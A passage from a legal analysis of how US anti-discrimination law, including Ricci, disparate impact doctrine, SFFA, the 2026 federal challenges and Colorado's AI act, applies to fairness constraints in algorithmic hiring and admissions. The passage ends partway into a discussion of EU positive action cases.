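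The closest precedent for these early stages is *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). Nassau County had settled a discrimination suit by the Justice Department over its police hiring, but its next two entrance exams still put Black applicants at a disadvantage. In 1994 the county gave about 25,000 people a new exam with 25 sections, which experts for both sides had helped develop. The experts studied the results and recommended scoring only nine sections. That version still predicted job performance, and it reduced the disadvantage to Black applicants without eliminating it. Unsuccessful applicants sued because the county had designed the exam with race in mind.

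A federal appeals court ruled for the county. All applicants had taken the same exam, and the county had scored them on the same nine sections. The court held that wanting to reduce the harm to Black applicants was not the same as intending to discriminate against others.

The exam's sections resemble a model's features. The experts chose the sections after seeing how applicants had answered, much as a developer chooses features after seeing data. But *Hayden* binds federal courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and it was decided ten years before *Ricci*, in which New Haven lost because it discarded a promotion exam after seeing who had done well. A developer takes less legal risk by choosing features before the model scores any real applicants.

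*Hayden* also gives some support to choosing among finished models. Suppose an employer trains 50 models, finds that five predict equally well, and picks the one with the smallest gap between S and T. It then uses that model to score every applicant, as the county did with its nine sections. Bent describes an automated version that would be harder to defend. A computer rapidly tries one selection rule after another until minority applicants succeed at four-fifths or more of the majority's rate, an old EEOC rule of thumb. Each attempt looks like an ordinary redesign, but the search cannot end until it reaches a ratio fixed in advance, and Bent concedes that this invites comparison with a quota.

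Constrained training, which uses race only while the developer is building the model, automates a similar search. Several vendors of hiring software advertise it, but Kim calls its legal status quite uncertain. Hiding race from the finished model cannot be enough to make the training lawful, because it would still be intentional discrimination if a company used racial data to find the best proxies for Black applicants and trained a model to reject anyone who had them.

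For constraints with better motives, Kim suggests looking at the developer's reasons. A model is harder to defend if its only aim is proportional results than if the developer can say, for instance, that a feature was unreliable or reflected past discrimination. By this standard, the hiring model that favored long hair would be very hard to defend, because its developer could give no reason to care about hair except that long hair was more common among women.

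Using race as an input is riskier still, since two people with the same record can then get different scores. Setting a different threshold for each group more openly treats people with the same record differently. Kim, who defends many race-aware methods, thinks that taking a fixed percentage of the top scorers from each racial group probably violates the law, as does adjusting scores to produce proportional results. Section 703(l) bans such adjustments to employment tests, and in other settings they face the courts' objection to quotas and racial balancing. A private employer with a valid plan under *Weber* may have a defense where Section 703(l) does not apply.

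Dwork and colleagues' procedure for fair affirmative action requires knowing whether each person belongs to S or T at the time of the decision, and it aims at a fixed proportion. These are the two features that worry courts most. Their Lipschitz condition is much safer on its own, and Bent thinks a rule of this kind may not be a racial classification. That view is persuasive if the metric does not use race, but less so for Dwork and colleagues' adjusted metric, which changes the distance between two people based on their group membership.

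### Whether a race-aware model needs a defense

Bent assumes that an employer who adds a race-aware constraint will have to defend it. A person, not the machine, decides to add the constraint, and under *Ricci* that decision is still based on race even if its purpose is good. To show causation, a rejected applicant could have a programmer delete the constraint and run the program again. If the program then selects the applicant, Bent considers this unusually strong evidence that race made the difference. The employer's most promising defense would then be a voluntary affirmative action plan under *Weber* and *Johnson*.

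Many employers cannot show the imbalance in a traditionally segregated job that those cases require. Bent would let them rely on a forecast instead. If tests showed that an unconstrained model would probably produce a disparity large enough to start a discrimination case, the employer could add a constraint before using the model. This extension is the weakest part of the argument. It drew support from EEOC guidelines that allowed employers to act against "potential adverse impact", which the agency rescinded in June 2026. Courts would also have to extend *Weber* to employers with no existing imbalance, while the Justice Department is trying to get *Weber* overturned.

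Kim thinks that Bent, like Ho and Xiang, concedes too much by starting with a defense, because an employer that removes a source of bias has not discriminated and so has nothing to justify. In *Duffy v. Wolle*, for example, an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a diverse pool of applicants, and a man who lost the job to a woman sued. A federal appeals court held that having to compete against more qualified people is not a harm the law recognizes. Kim also warns that employers may stop looking for bias if every attempt to fix it puts them under suspicion.

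This is convincing for recruitment, better data and better labels. To defend using race as an input, Kim must also argue that nobody can say what would have happened without it. Developers choose among many datasets, features and types of model, and even a different random sample of the training data can change who succeeds. No single model is the correct one to compare with, so Bent's test of deleting the constraint uses an arbitrary baseline. A white applicant might show that a race-aware model changed their odds, but other white applicants' odds may have improved.

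Admissions models do show this randomness, but a plaintiff's expert can retrain each version many times, as Lee and colleagues did. If an applicant succeeds in 90 percent of runs without the constraint and 10 percent with it, chance is a poor explanation for the difference. A Title VII plaintiff can also win by showing that race was a "motivating factor", even if the employer would have made the same decision without it, although the employer can then avoid some remedies. Uncertainty about the baseline may therefore reduce what a plaintiff recovers without defeating the claim.

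*SFFA*, decided after Kim wrote, makes this argument even harder to defend. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that race must be a "negative" if some racial groups "would be admitted in greater numbers" without it. This is close to Bent's test, applied to groups. Hellman's *The Zero-Sum Argument* argues that, by the same reasoning, Harvard's preference for alumni's children is a racial negative, since fewer non-white applicants get in because of it. The Court is unlikely to go that far, but the essay shows that Roberts's reasoning depends on a policy's effects as well as its wording.

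Hellman makes a narrower case for using race inside an algorithm, based on accuracy. Unstable housing might predict reoffending better for white defendants than for Black defendants. A model given each defendant's race could count unstable housing only for those defendants for whom it is informative. *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* calls this using "different tracks" and distinguishes it from setting different thresholds. Hellman argues that some racial classifications, such as those in police descriptions of suspects, are not disparate treatment. An officer who looks for a man of the race a witness reported is not relying on a belief about that race.

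The comparison with suspect descriptions is the weak point. A description concerns one particular person, but a track depends on a generalization that unstable housing is less informative about members of a racial group. A white defendant could point to a Black defendant with the same record and the same housing problems who received a lower risk score. *Manhart* also involved an accurate generalization built into a formula, and the Court still held the formula unlawful. Kim replies that race alone does not determine the result because housing matters too, but under Title VII race does not have to be the only cause. Tracks may be good policy where they reduce errors for everyone, but a developer should not expect a court to accept them on that ground.

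Nachbar, in *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), treats rejecting a model because its results are racially unequal and adopting a replacement as separate decisions, though other writers combine them. Different legal requirements apply to each, which gives employers more freedom than a single ban on race-conscious changes would. Nachbar describes discrimination law as a "side constraint", which rules out certain reasons for a decision but does not give a developer a fairness score to maximize.

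The separation works well when a company drops a bad résumé screener and later commissions a new one that predicts a better measure of performance. It works less well if the company judges every possible replacement by its racial gap, because the company then rejects the old model and chooses the new one for the same reason. In constrained training, the computer rejects one model and chooses another at every step, and the racial reason applies throughout.

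These disagreements matter less for fair affirmative action than for other methods. Kim thinks proportional targets are probably unlawful. Bent considers parity constraints the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Nachbar calls changing a decision process to produce balanced outcomes "extremely problematic". Hellman's argument for tracks depends on accuracy, which parity usually reduces.

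### Neutral criteria chosen for their effect on diversity

A university or employer can also pursue diversity without recording anyone's race. After a federal appeals court barred the University of Texas from considering race in the 1990s, the legislature guaranteed admission to students in the top tenth of their high school class, a plan that later came up in *Fisher*. Many Texas schools were largely segregated, so the plan admitted more Black and Hispanic students than test scores alone would have. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg said that "race consciousness, not blindness" was behind it. No justice in *Fisher* questioned whether the plan was constitutional.

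The plan uses relative similarity, with schools in place of racial groups. If every member of S attended one school and every member of T another, the plan would choose the same students as ranking by grades within each race. Real schools are more mixed, so the plan also helps white students at mostly Black schools and does little for Black students who rank lower at mostly white ones.

In the *SFFA* arguments, Justice Elena Kagan asked why a university could use such a plan to increase racial diversity if it could not use race itself. Hellman (2024), in *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means*, explains the difficulty by imagining a university that rejects applicants from certain ZIP codes because Black people live there. Courts would treat that as racial discrimination. Under *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a neutral policy is unlawful if the government adopted it "because of"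 its harm to a group, but not if it acted merely "in spite of" that harm. If ZIP codes chosen to exclude Black students are unlawful, someone could argue that class rank chosen to include them is unlawful too.

The lawyer for Students for Fair Admissions replied that a race-neutral plan would be a problem only if the university would not have adopted it for non-racial reasons alone. In their *SFFA* opinions, several conservative justices spoke favorably of race-neutral alternatives. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that Harvard could nearly reproduce its racial mix by giving poor applicants half the advantage it gave recruited athletes and ending preferences for the children of donors, alumni and faculty. But none of the justices said whether a university could make those changes in order to reproduce its racial mix.

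*Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023) tested the question at Thomas Jefferson, a selective Virginia high school. The school board's new admissions system reserved places for students from each middle school and considered factors such as family income, but evaluators did not know applicants' race. Asian American students' share of offers fell from about 73 percent to 54 percent. A group of parents sued, arguing that the board had made the change to balance the school racially.

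The appeals court upheld the changes by a vote of two to one. The majority compared Asian American students' share of offers with their share of applicants, about 49 percent, instead of with their share of offers the year before. By that measure, they were still doing better than average. The comparison resembles a test for statistical parity, but the court used it to decide whether the policy had harmed a group, not to set a target for admissions.

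The judges also disagreed about motive. Judge Toby Heytens thought it would be a "judicial bait-and-switch" to forbid neutral methods after courts had spent decades telling schools to try them first. Judge Allison Rushing, dissenting, thought that a plan to balance a school racially required strict scrutiny even if its criteria were neutral. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which does not mean it approved of the result. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, objected that the appeals court majority's comparison would let a school discriminate against a successful group as long as it remained successful.

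In 2024 a federal appeals court in New York took a position closer to Alito's when it ruled in a case about the city's selective high schools. It held that Asian American applicants who could prove a discriminatory motive needed to show only that the policy had hurt some of them, even if the group as a whole had not lost places.

Hellman thinks the puzzle comes from combining two separate rules. Equal protection forbids governments to treat people differently by race, and it forbids them to act intending to cause harm. A percentage plan follows the first rule because it applies the same criterion to everyone, and it also follows the second if its purpose is to include people. Hellman argues courts should not combine the two rules into a ban on neutral policies that aim at a racial result. Otherwise a city might have to satisfy strict scrutiny before funding birth assistants to reduce Black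 mothers' higher death rate.

This works well for the birth assistants, who can help some mothers without taking anything from others, but it is less secure for a school with a fixed number of places. If a board wants more Black and Hispanic students and knows that most of the extra places would otherwise go to Asian American applicants, a judge may not believe that the loss was only a side effect. Roberts's argument that admissions are "zero-sum" supports that suspicion, although he was discussing explicit preferences.

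The Justice Department rejects Hellman's conclusion. In guidance issued in July 2025, it warned organizations that receive federal money about "unlawful proxies". The department considers neutral criteria unlawful if an organization chooses them because they correlate with race or sex and intends to give a group an advantage. Its examples include targeting recruitment at certain places, asking for statements about overcoming obstacles, and reserving scholarships for first-generation students to increase a racial group's participation. It recommended criteria such as academic merit and financial hardship, provided the organization did not choose them for demographic reasons. The guidance does not bind courts, but it helps explain the department's later finding against the Davis medical school over the school's scale of disadvantage.

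Dwork and colleagues see little practical difference between an attribute and a good proxy for it, since a hostile company can discriminate just as effectively with either. Courts also object to proxies used to discriminate, but they have often allowed neutral criteria chosen to include people. Texas could use class rank to increase diversity, for example, but Michigan could not add 20 points to an applicant's score for race. A developer may therefore find that a proxy is legally safer than race itself, even though it is less precise. Courts can see that imprecision as an advantage, because people of every race can benefit from the criterion and nobody receives a place simply for belonging to a group.

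The department's guidance brings it closer to Dwork and colleagues' view that a proxy can substitute for the attribute itself. But Dwork and colleagues conclude that a designer should use group membership openly to make decisions fair, while the department concludes that a designer who wants to help a racial group may use neither the attribute nor the proxy.

The legality of a design Bent proposed in 2020 depends on this dispute. An employer would hide race from a hiring model but require it to make the same prediction if an applicant's neighborhood changed from a poor, mostly minority one to a wealthy, mostly white one. Bent called this "algorithmic affirmative action by proxy" and compared it with the Texas plan. An employer that describes its purpose in those words would now be giving the Justice Department evidence against itself. Another employer could use identical code to help applicants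 from poor neighborhoods whatever their race, and its defense would depend on emails, meeting notes and test results showing why it chose the rule.

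## Correcting a model to avoid disparate impact

An employer whose hiring model selects far fewer people from S than from T may have a legal reason to change the model, apart from any wish for a more diverse workforce. If the employer can't justify the model, Title VII can make it liable for the gap. Disparate impact is the part of US discrimination law closest to statistical parity, because every case starts with a comparison of selection rates. But if an employer changes its process because of those rates, people who lose out can sue for disparate treatment. Since 2025, the federal government has also been trying to eliminate as much disparate impact law as it can.

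### The three steps of a disparate impact case

The Supreme Court created the disparate impact doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, had confined Black workers to its lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect, it added written tests to the high school diploma it already required for better jobs. In the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state and 12 percent of Black men had finished high school. White employees who had started before these requirements existed were doing the same jobs well without meeting them. Although the lower courts found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly connected to doing the work well. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991.

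A worker must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An imbalance in the workforce is not enough by itself. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), most of the unskilled workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery were nonwhite and most of the better-paid staff were white. The Court refused to infer disparate impact from that contrast because it feared that doing so would lead employers to adopt quotas. With a hiring model, the worker can usually point to the score or the cutoff. If the parts of a decision process can't be separated, the statute lets the worker challenge the whole process as one practice, which helps when a model combines hundreds of inputs.

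The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity." Title VII does not define either phrase. An employer with a hiring model would typically try to show that its scores predict job outcomes that matter, such as sales or accidents. Barocas and Selbst feared in 2016 that most models would pass this test easily, because developers build them to predict. The defense is weaker if the model predicts a questionable measure, such as biased supervisors' ratings.

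If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would produce a smaller disparity.

An employer can therefore win a disparate impact case despite very unequal selection rates, and can lose one even after reaching parity. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency used a written exam to decide who could be considered for promotion. About 54 percent of Black candidates passed, compared with 80 percent of white candidates. The agency then chose among those who had passed, and promoted 23 percent of all Black candidates and 14 percent of all white candidates. The Court held that this result was no defense to a claim by Black candidates who had failed the exam, because Title VII protects individuals and the exam had excluded them from consideration.

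### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include a rule of thumb for the first step. If a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest rate for any group, the agencies generally treat it as evidence of disparate impact.

Suppose 900 people from T and 100 from S apply for a job, and a model selects 180 from T, or 20 percent. Four-fifths of 20 percent is 16 percent, so the employer meets the four-fifths rule if the model selects at least 16 people from S. If it selects 15, the ratio of the two selection rates is 0.75, which is below the 0.8 threshold.

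The rule uses the ratio of the rates, while Dwork and colleagues' version of statistical parity uses their difference. Either criterion can be met when the other is not, as the table shows for a tolerance ε of 0.05.

| T selected | S selected | Ratio | Difference | Four-fifths rule | Parity within 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 0.75 | 0.05 | Not met | Met |
| 90% | 80% | 0.89 | 0.10 | Met | Not met |
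| 2% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.01 | Not met | Met |

The ratio also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. In the second row, the employer comfortably meets the rule but rejects S at twice the rate of T. The difference between the two groups' rates is 0.10 either way.

Neither measure accounts for chance. If the employer in the example chose its 195 people by lottery, it would select 15 or fewer from S about one time in seven. With ten times as many applicants and selection rates of 20 and 17 percent, the employer would meet the four-fifths rule, but a lottery would produce a gap that large against S only slightly more than one time in a hundred. For this reason, the guidelines allow agencies to disregard a low ratio based on small numbers and to act on a higher one if the gap is statistically and practically significant. Courts often rely on significance tests and treat the four-fifths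 rule as a rough guide.

An employer whose selection rates fall short of the four-fifths ratio may still justify its practice, whereas a parity constraint rules out any model that violates it. A developer who tunes a model to a ratio of exactly 0.8 is treating a threshold for investigation as a target, and reaching it doesn't guarantee that the model is legally safe.

### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

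The third step of a disparate impact case matters more for models than it did for paper exams. Writing and testing a new exam took months, so a worker rarely had a tested alternative to offer. A developer can train hundreds of models in a day. Many of them will be about equally accurate but select different people, which is called predictive multiplicity. Some will also have a smaller gap between groups, and lawyers and computer scientists call such a model a less discriminatory algorithm.

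A developer can look for one by retraining the same model with different random starting points, or by removing inputs one at a time to find any that widen the gap without improving accuracy much. The developer can also add a penalty for the gap to the training objective and train a series of models with increasing penalties, to see how much accuracy falls as the gap shrinks.

Suppose an employer tests four models on records of 2,000 past applicants, half from S and half from T.

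| Model | Accuracy | T selected | S selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, now in use | 81.0% | 20% | 12% | 0.60 |
| B | 80.9% | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| C | 80.8% | 20% | 17% | 0.85 |
| D | 79.0% | 20% | 20% | 1.00 |

With 2,000 records, a difference of 0.2 points in accuracy could easily be chance, so a rejected applicant from S would have a good argument under disparate impact law that model C works as well for the employer as model A. The applicant would have a poor argument for model D because its loss of 2 points is probably real, but a developer who requires parity would choose D.

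If a developer picks the model with the smallest gap out of hundreds, that gap will be small partly by chance, and it is likely to be wider among new applicants. Testing the chosen model on records not used in the search shows how much of the improvement is real.

Title VII does not expressly require employers to search for an alternative. It puts the burden of finding one on the worker, who usually can't see the model or its training data until a lawsuit is under way. Many employers also buy their models from vendors and cannot retrain them. An employer that does search and then keeps model A gives anyone who sues strong evidence, since its own records would show that it rejected a better option.

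### *Ricci v. DeStefano*

In late 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consulting firm $100,000 to write the exams. The firm studied the jobs first and surveyed extra minority firefighters, so that the questions would not favor white candidates. Under the city's contract with the firefighters' union, a written exam counted for 60 percent of the score and an oral exam for 40 percent.

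| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Every minority pass rate was below four-fifths of the white rate. The city also had to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers, so only 10 candidates, all white, were eligible for the eight lieutenant jobs. Seven white and two Hispanic candidates were eligible for the seven captain jobs.

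The city's lawyers warned that minority firefighters could sue if the city used the results, while others threatened to sue if it did not. After several hearings, the civil service board split two to two on whether to certify the results, so nobody was promoted. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued for disparate treatment. One of them, Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had spent more than $1,000 on books and on having someone record them, and placed sixth among the 77 lieutenant candidates.

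In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that the city had rejected the results because too many of the top candidates were white, which was disparate treatment unless the city had a valid defense. The city argued that it was trying to avoid disparate impact. Kennedy held that an employer can rely on that defense only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

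The unequal pass rates were only the first step toward liability. To have a strong basis, the city also needed evidence that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally good alternative. Kennedy found no such evidence. The consulting firm had offered a report on the exams' validity, but the city never asked for it. One suggested alternative gave the oral exam 70 percent of the weight, but nobody had shown that this would identify good officers equally well. Another would have grouped similar scores into bands, but Kennedy thought introducing bands after seeing the results would violate section 703(l), the ban on adjusting test scores by race. He wrote that "fear of litigation alone" could not justify relying on race against people who had earned promotion.

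Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, would have asked only whether the city had good cause to doubt that the exams were necessary. She thought the city did, since the 60/40 split came from a union contract, not from a study of what makes a good fire officer. Nearby Bridgeport had given the oral exam more weight and seen more equal results.

Kennedy added that if minority firefighters now sued, the city could defend itself by pointing to the Court's decision. Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter with the best oral score among the lieutenant candidates, sued over the 60/40 split anyway, and in 2011 a federal appeals court let the case proceed. An employer in New Haven's position can lose a case for discarding a test and still have to defend another over how it scored the test.

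### What *Ricci* means for a developer

*Ricci* can be read narrowly, as a decision about taking away results people had already earned. The firefighters had studied for months under published rules, and the city threw out the results once it knew who had done well. Kennedy distinguished this from an employer's decisions "before administering a test," when it may consider how to design the test to give people of every race a fair opportunity.

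On the broad reading, the city violated Title VII because it acted on racial results. A developer who retrains a model because of a racial gap does the same, and the timing is secondary. Bent took this view when he argued that an employer would have to defend a race-aware constraint.

| When the employer changes the model because of a racial gap | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Before it scores any real applicant | Lawful | Lawful only with a strong basis in evidence |
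| After it has scored applicants, to change who among them succeeds | Lawful only with a strong basis in evidence | Lawful only with a strong basis in evidence |
| After a hiring round, for future applicants | Lawful | Lawful only with a strong basis in evidence |

The narrow reading fits the opinion better, because under the broad reading Kennedy's passage about design would permit little. The narrow reading also fits *Hayden*, the Nassau County police exam case, except that the county chose which sections to score after applicants had taken the exam.

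Models don't always fit this timeline. New Haven gave its exam once, but a retailer's hiring model may score applicants every day. If the retailer replaces the model on a Monday, people who applied on Friday and are still waiting could argue that they lost a place they would have had under the old model. The change would be easier to defend if the retailer applied the new model only to people who apply after it. Testing on old records also raises less concern than rescoring waiting applicants, because the developer sees the racial pattern without knowing which of those applicants will gain or lose.

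A search for a less discriminatory algorithm can also produce the evidence that New Haven lacked. If an employer has shown that model C is as accurate as model A, it has good reason to think it would lose a disparate impact case for keeping A. That could justify switching to C even on the broad reading. It would not justify switching to model D, because a worker could not win by proposing a less accurate alternative. Avoiding disparate impact is therefore a reason to reduce a gap only as far as an equally effective model allows, which will often fall short of parity.

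### The federal government's attack on disparate impact

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible," as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). It directs the EEOC and other agencies to make such cases a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). The EEOC decided to stop investigating them. Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, its only Democratic appointee, objected that employers were increasingly using AI tools that can have built-in biases, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

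On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional (*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, 2026). The office advises federal agencies on the law, and the EEOC's chair had asked for its opinion.

The office reasons that because nearly every hiring practice has an unequal effect on some group, an employer that could be liable for any unequal effect will watch its racial results and adjust its decisions to improve them. In the office's view, adjusting decisions because of race is discrimination, and the government may not pressure employers to do what it may not do itself. The office calls the EEOC's approach a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate," and its main example is New Haven. It acknowledges in a footnote that the city lost because it could not show that liability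 was likely, but still treats the case as proof that employers face this pressure.

To save the statute, the office would limit liability at each step of a case.

- The worker must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, from the first filing onward.
- The employer need only show that the practice is a reasonable or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks would count as job related from the start.
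- The worker's alternative must be equally effective, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable," the employer wins.

Under these limits, the employer with four models could probably keep model A. It would need only a plausible link between the model and the job, and it could argue that C's 0.2-point loss of accuracy might be real. A worker would have the best chance against an employer that turned down an improvement that clearly had no drawbacks. The office accepts that such a refusal can support an inference of intentional discrimination.

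The office bases its limits on *Griggs*, *Wards Cove* and two later decisions. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims over housing, but said that imposing liability for a statistical gap alone would raise serious constitutional questions. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), it narrowed the Voting Rights Act's ban on discriminatory results, so that a state is liable only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office wants to "update" Title VII in the same way. It also cites *SFFA* on racial classifications and *Ames* on equal protection for majority workers, and draws heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci*, in which he predicted a "war between disparate impact and equal protection."

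None of these decisions held Title VII's disparate impact provisions unconstitutional. Duke Power lost *Griggs* even though the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, and the office has to argue that the facts suggested such intent anyway. *Inclusive Communities* expanded disparate impact law. The office's opening quotation about tension with "our colorblind Constitution" comes from *Allen v. Milligan*, a voting case decided a week earlier, with the words "disparate-impact" and "Title VII" inserted in brackets. The second limit also fits the statute badly, because Congress required the employer to demonstrate business necessity, and a presumption that tests are job related relieves the employer of much of that burden. Still, *Callais* suggests that the present Court is willing to narrow a law of this kind, so the argument could succeed.

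The office also objected that the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines make validating a test too burdensome, since they list 19 to 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the method. It faulted the EEOC's 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action for letting employers use racial goals to counter a "potential adverse impact" without strong evidence that they would otherwise be liable and without a clear end point. It wrote that "some might argue" later decisions have fatally undercut *Weber* and *Johnson*, the cases that allow some voluntary plans, but it did not declare those cases invalid.

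In a footnote, the office adds that an employer cannot defend a neutral hiring practice by saying it makes the workforce more racially diverse. Disparate impact law protects every race, so if an employer used neutral inputs to tune a model toward parity, a white applicant could use that law to challenge the model. The employer would then have to explain how those inputs relate to the job.

Three weeks later the EEOC rescinded the 1979 affirmative action guidelines and section 607 of its compliance manual. It voted on June 29, and the rescission of the guidelines took effect on July 6, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). The vote did not change the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. Law360 reported that the EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind its disparate impact guidelines to the White House for review, but it does not appear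 to have made the rescission final by early December. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring rules.

### Replies to the opinion

Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, a law professor at Columbia, answered the opinion in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that the office misdescribes how a disparate impact case works, because Title VII doesn't require racial proportionality. They also say the office has no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate, and that it ignores decades of Supreme Court decisions applying the doctrine. They see no conflict between the doctrine and equal protection.

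They are right about what the statute requires. An employer whose practice produces unequal results can keep it if the employer can justify it and nobody offers an equally good alternative. The dispute over incentives is harder to settle. The Labor Department adopted race norming partly to avoid disparate impact, which is the kind of response the office fears. But Congress banned race norming in 1991, in the same act that wrote disparate impact into Title VII, so it had considered the danger and chosen to keep the doctrine. *Ricci* later added another safeguard. One federal program and one city's fire department are also weak evidence of how most employers behave now.

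Former EEOC officials published a separate rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell summarizes. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has forbidden practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, which is hard to reconcile with the office's claim that the statute concerns only motive. They also warn that the opinion would let employers use AI screening tools without checking them against the needs of the job. Charlotte Burrows, a former EEOC chair who signed the rebuttal, makes the same case in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She thinks disparate impact is one of the few existing ways to hold anyone accountable when a model rejects qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. A claim based on intent would be hard to bring then, since nobody may have intended to discriminate.

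The opinion binds federal agencies but not courts, and it leaves the statute as Congress wrote it in 1991. Workers can still sue their employers, and states can enforce their own laws. An employer that stops testing its model because the EEOC has lost interest could face a private suit over the results in a court that applies the older, stricter standard.

### Colorado's AI law

Colorado tried to go further than Title VII. Its 2024 law, SB 24-205, required companies that develop or use "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring or lending, to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law defined this as unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavors people because of a protected attribute. Companies would have had to look for foreseeable problems themselves, whereas Title VII leaves workers to challenge a practice after it causes harm.

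The definition excluded a company's own testing to find and prevent discrimination. It also excluded using a system solely to expand a pool of applicants, customers or participants in order to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination."

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to block the law before it took effect on June 30. According to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026), the company made six constitutional claims, based mainly on free speech and equal protection. xAI argued that developing a model is an expressive act and that the law would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views.

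The Justice Department intervened later that month. It argued that the law compelled discrimination because companies could avoid unequal results only by considering race and sex. It also argued that the diversity exception authorized discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, the department's civil rights chief, said the law excused discrimination for "good purposes," according to the Rocky Mountain Voice.

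The claim about compulsion applies the Office of Legal Counsel's argument about Title VII to a state. It has the same weakness, since a company could take reasonable care by testing its model, removing unreliable inputs and choosing among equally accurate versions, without equalizing anything. The claim about the exception is stronger, because a state that forbids disfavoring people by race except when the purpose is diversity seems to accept some racial discrimination. Colorado could have replied that expanding a pool sounds more like outreach than preference, and that a state exception cannot excuse anyone from Title VII. But the wording was loose enough that a lender might have read "customer pool" to cover the people it approves.

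No court has decided between these arguments. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes Weiser as "already skeptical" of the law. He joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to pause the case, and a magistrate judge granted the request on April 27. Colorado may not penalize violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

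On May 14, Colorado repealed the 2024 law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). The privacy group EPIC notes in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the new law drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged, which may leave the court with little or nothing to decide. But in July, a federal proposal against state AI laws still singled out Colorado's repealed ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

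The lawsuit was still pending and enforcement was suspended in early October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026). The attorney general's office had scheduled an October 26 hearing on rules to implement the new law. In November, Colorado elected its secretary of state, Jena Griswold, as the next attorney general (Law360, *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*). Because xAI sued Weiser in his official capacity, Griswold will inherit the case if it is still open when she takes office in January, and will then decide how hard to defend the new law.

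## Countries where targets and quotas are lawful

Many governments set the kind of numerical targets that US courts distrust. The European Union lets its member states aim for equal numbers of men and women in a line of work, but limits what an employer may do to reach that goal. India reserves fixed shares of government jobs and university places for listed groups. A parity algorithm would not fit either system exactly.

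### Positive action in the European Union

Europeans usually call affirmative action "positive action". EU law allows member states to adopt it but does not require them to. Outreach and training raise few legal problems, but the European Court of Justice closely reviews preferences in hiring and promotion. Its main rulings on positive action all concern sex.

In *Eckhard Kalanke v Freie Hansestadt Bremen* (1995), two employees of Bremen's parks department competed for a section manager post. A conciliation board found them equally qualified. Bremen's law gave priority to the woman, Heike Glissmann, because women held fewer than half of the posts in that pay bracket. The Court ruled that automatic priority was sex discrimination, and that the exception for measures promoting equal opportunity did not cover it. It also objected that Bremen aimed for equal representation at every level instead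 of promoting equal opportunity and letting representation follow.

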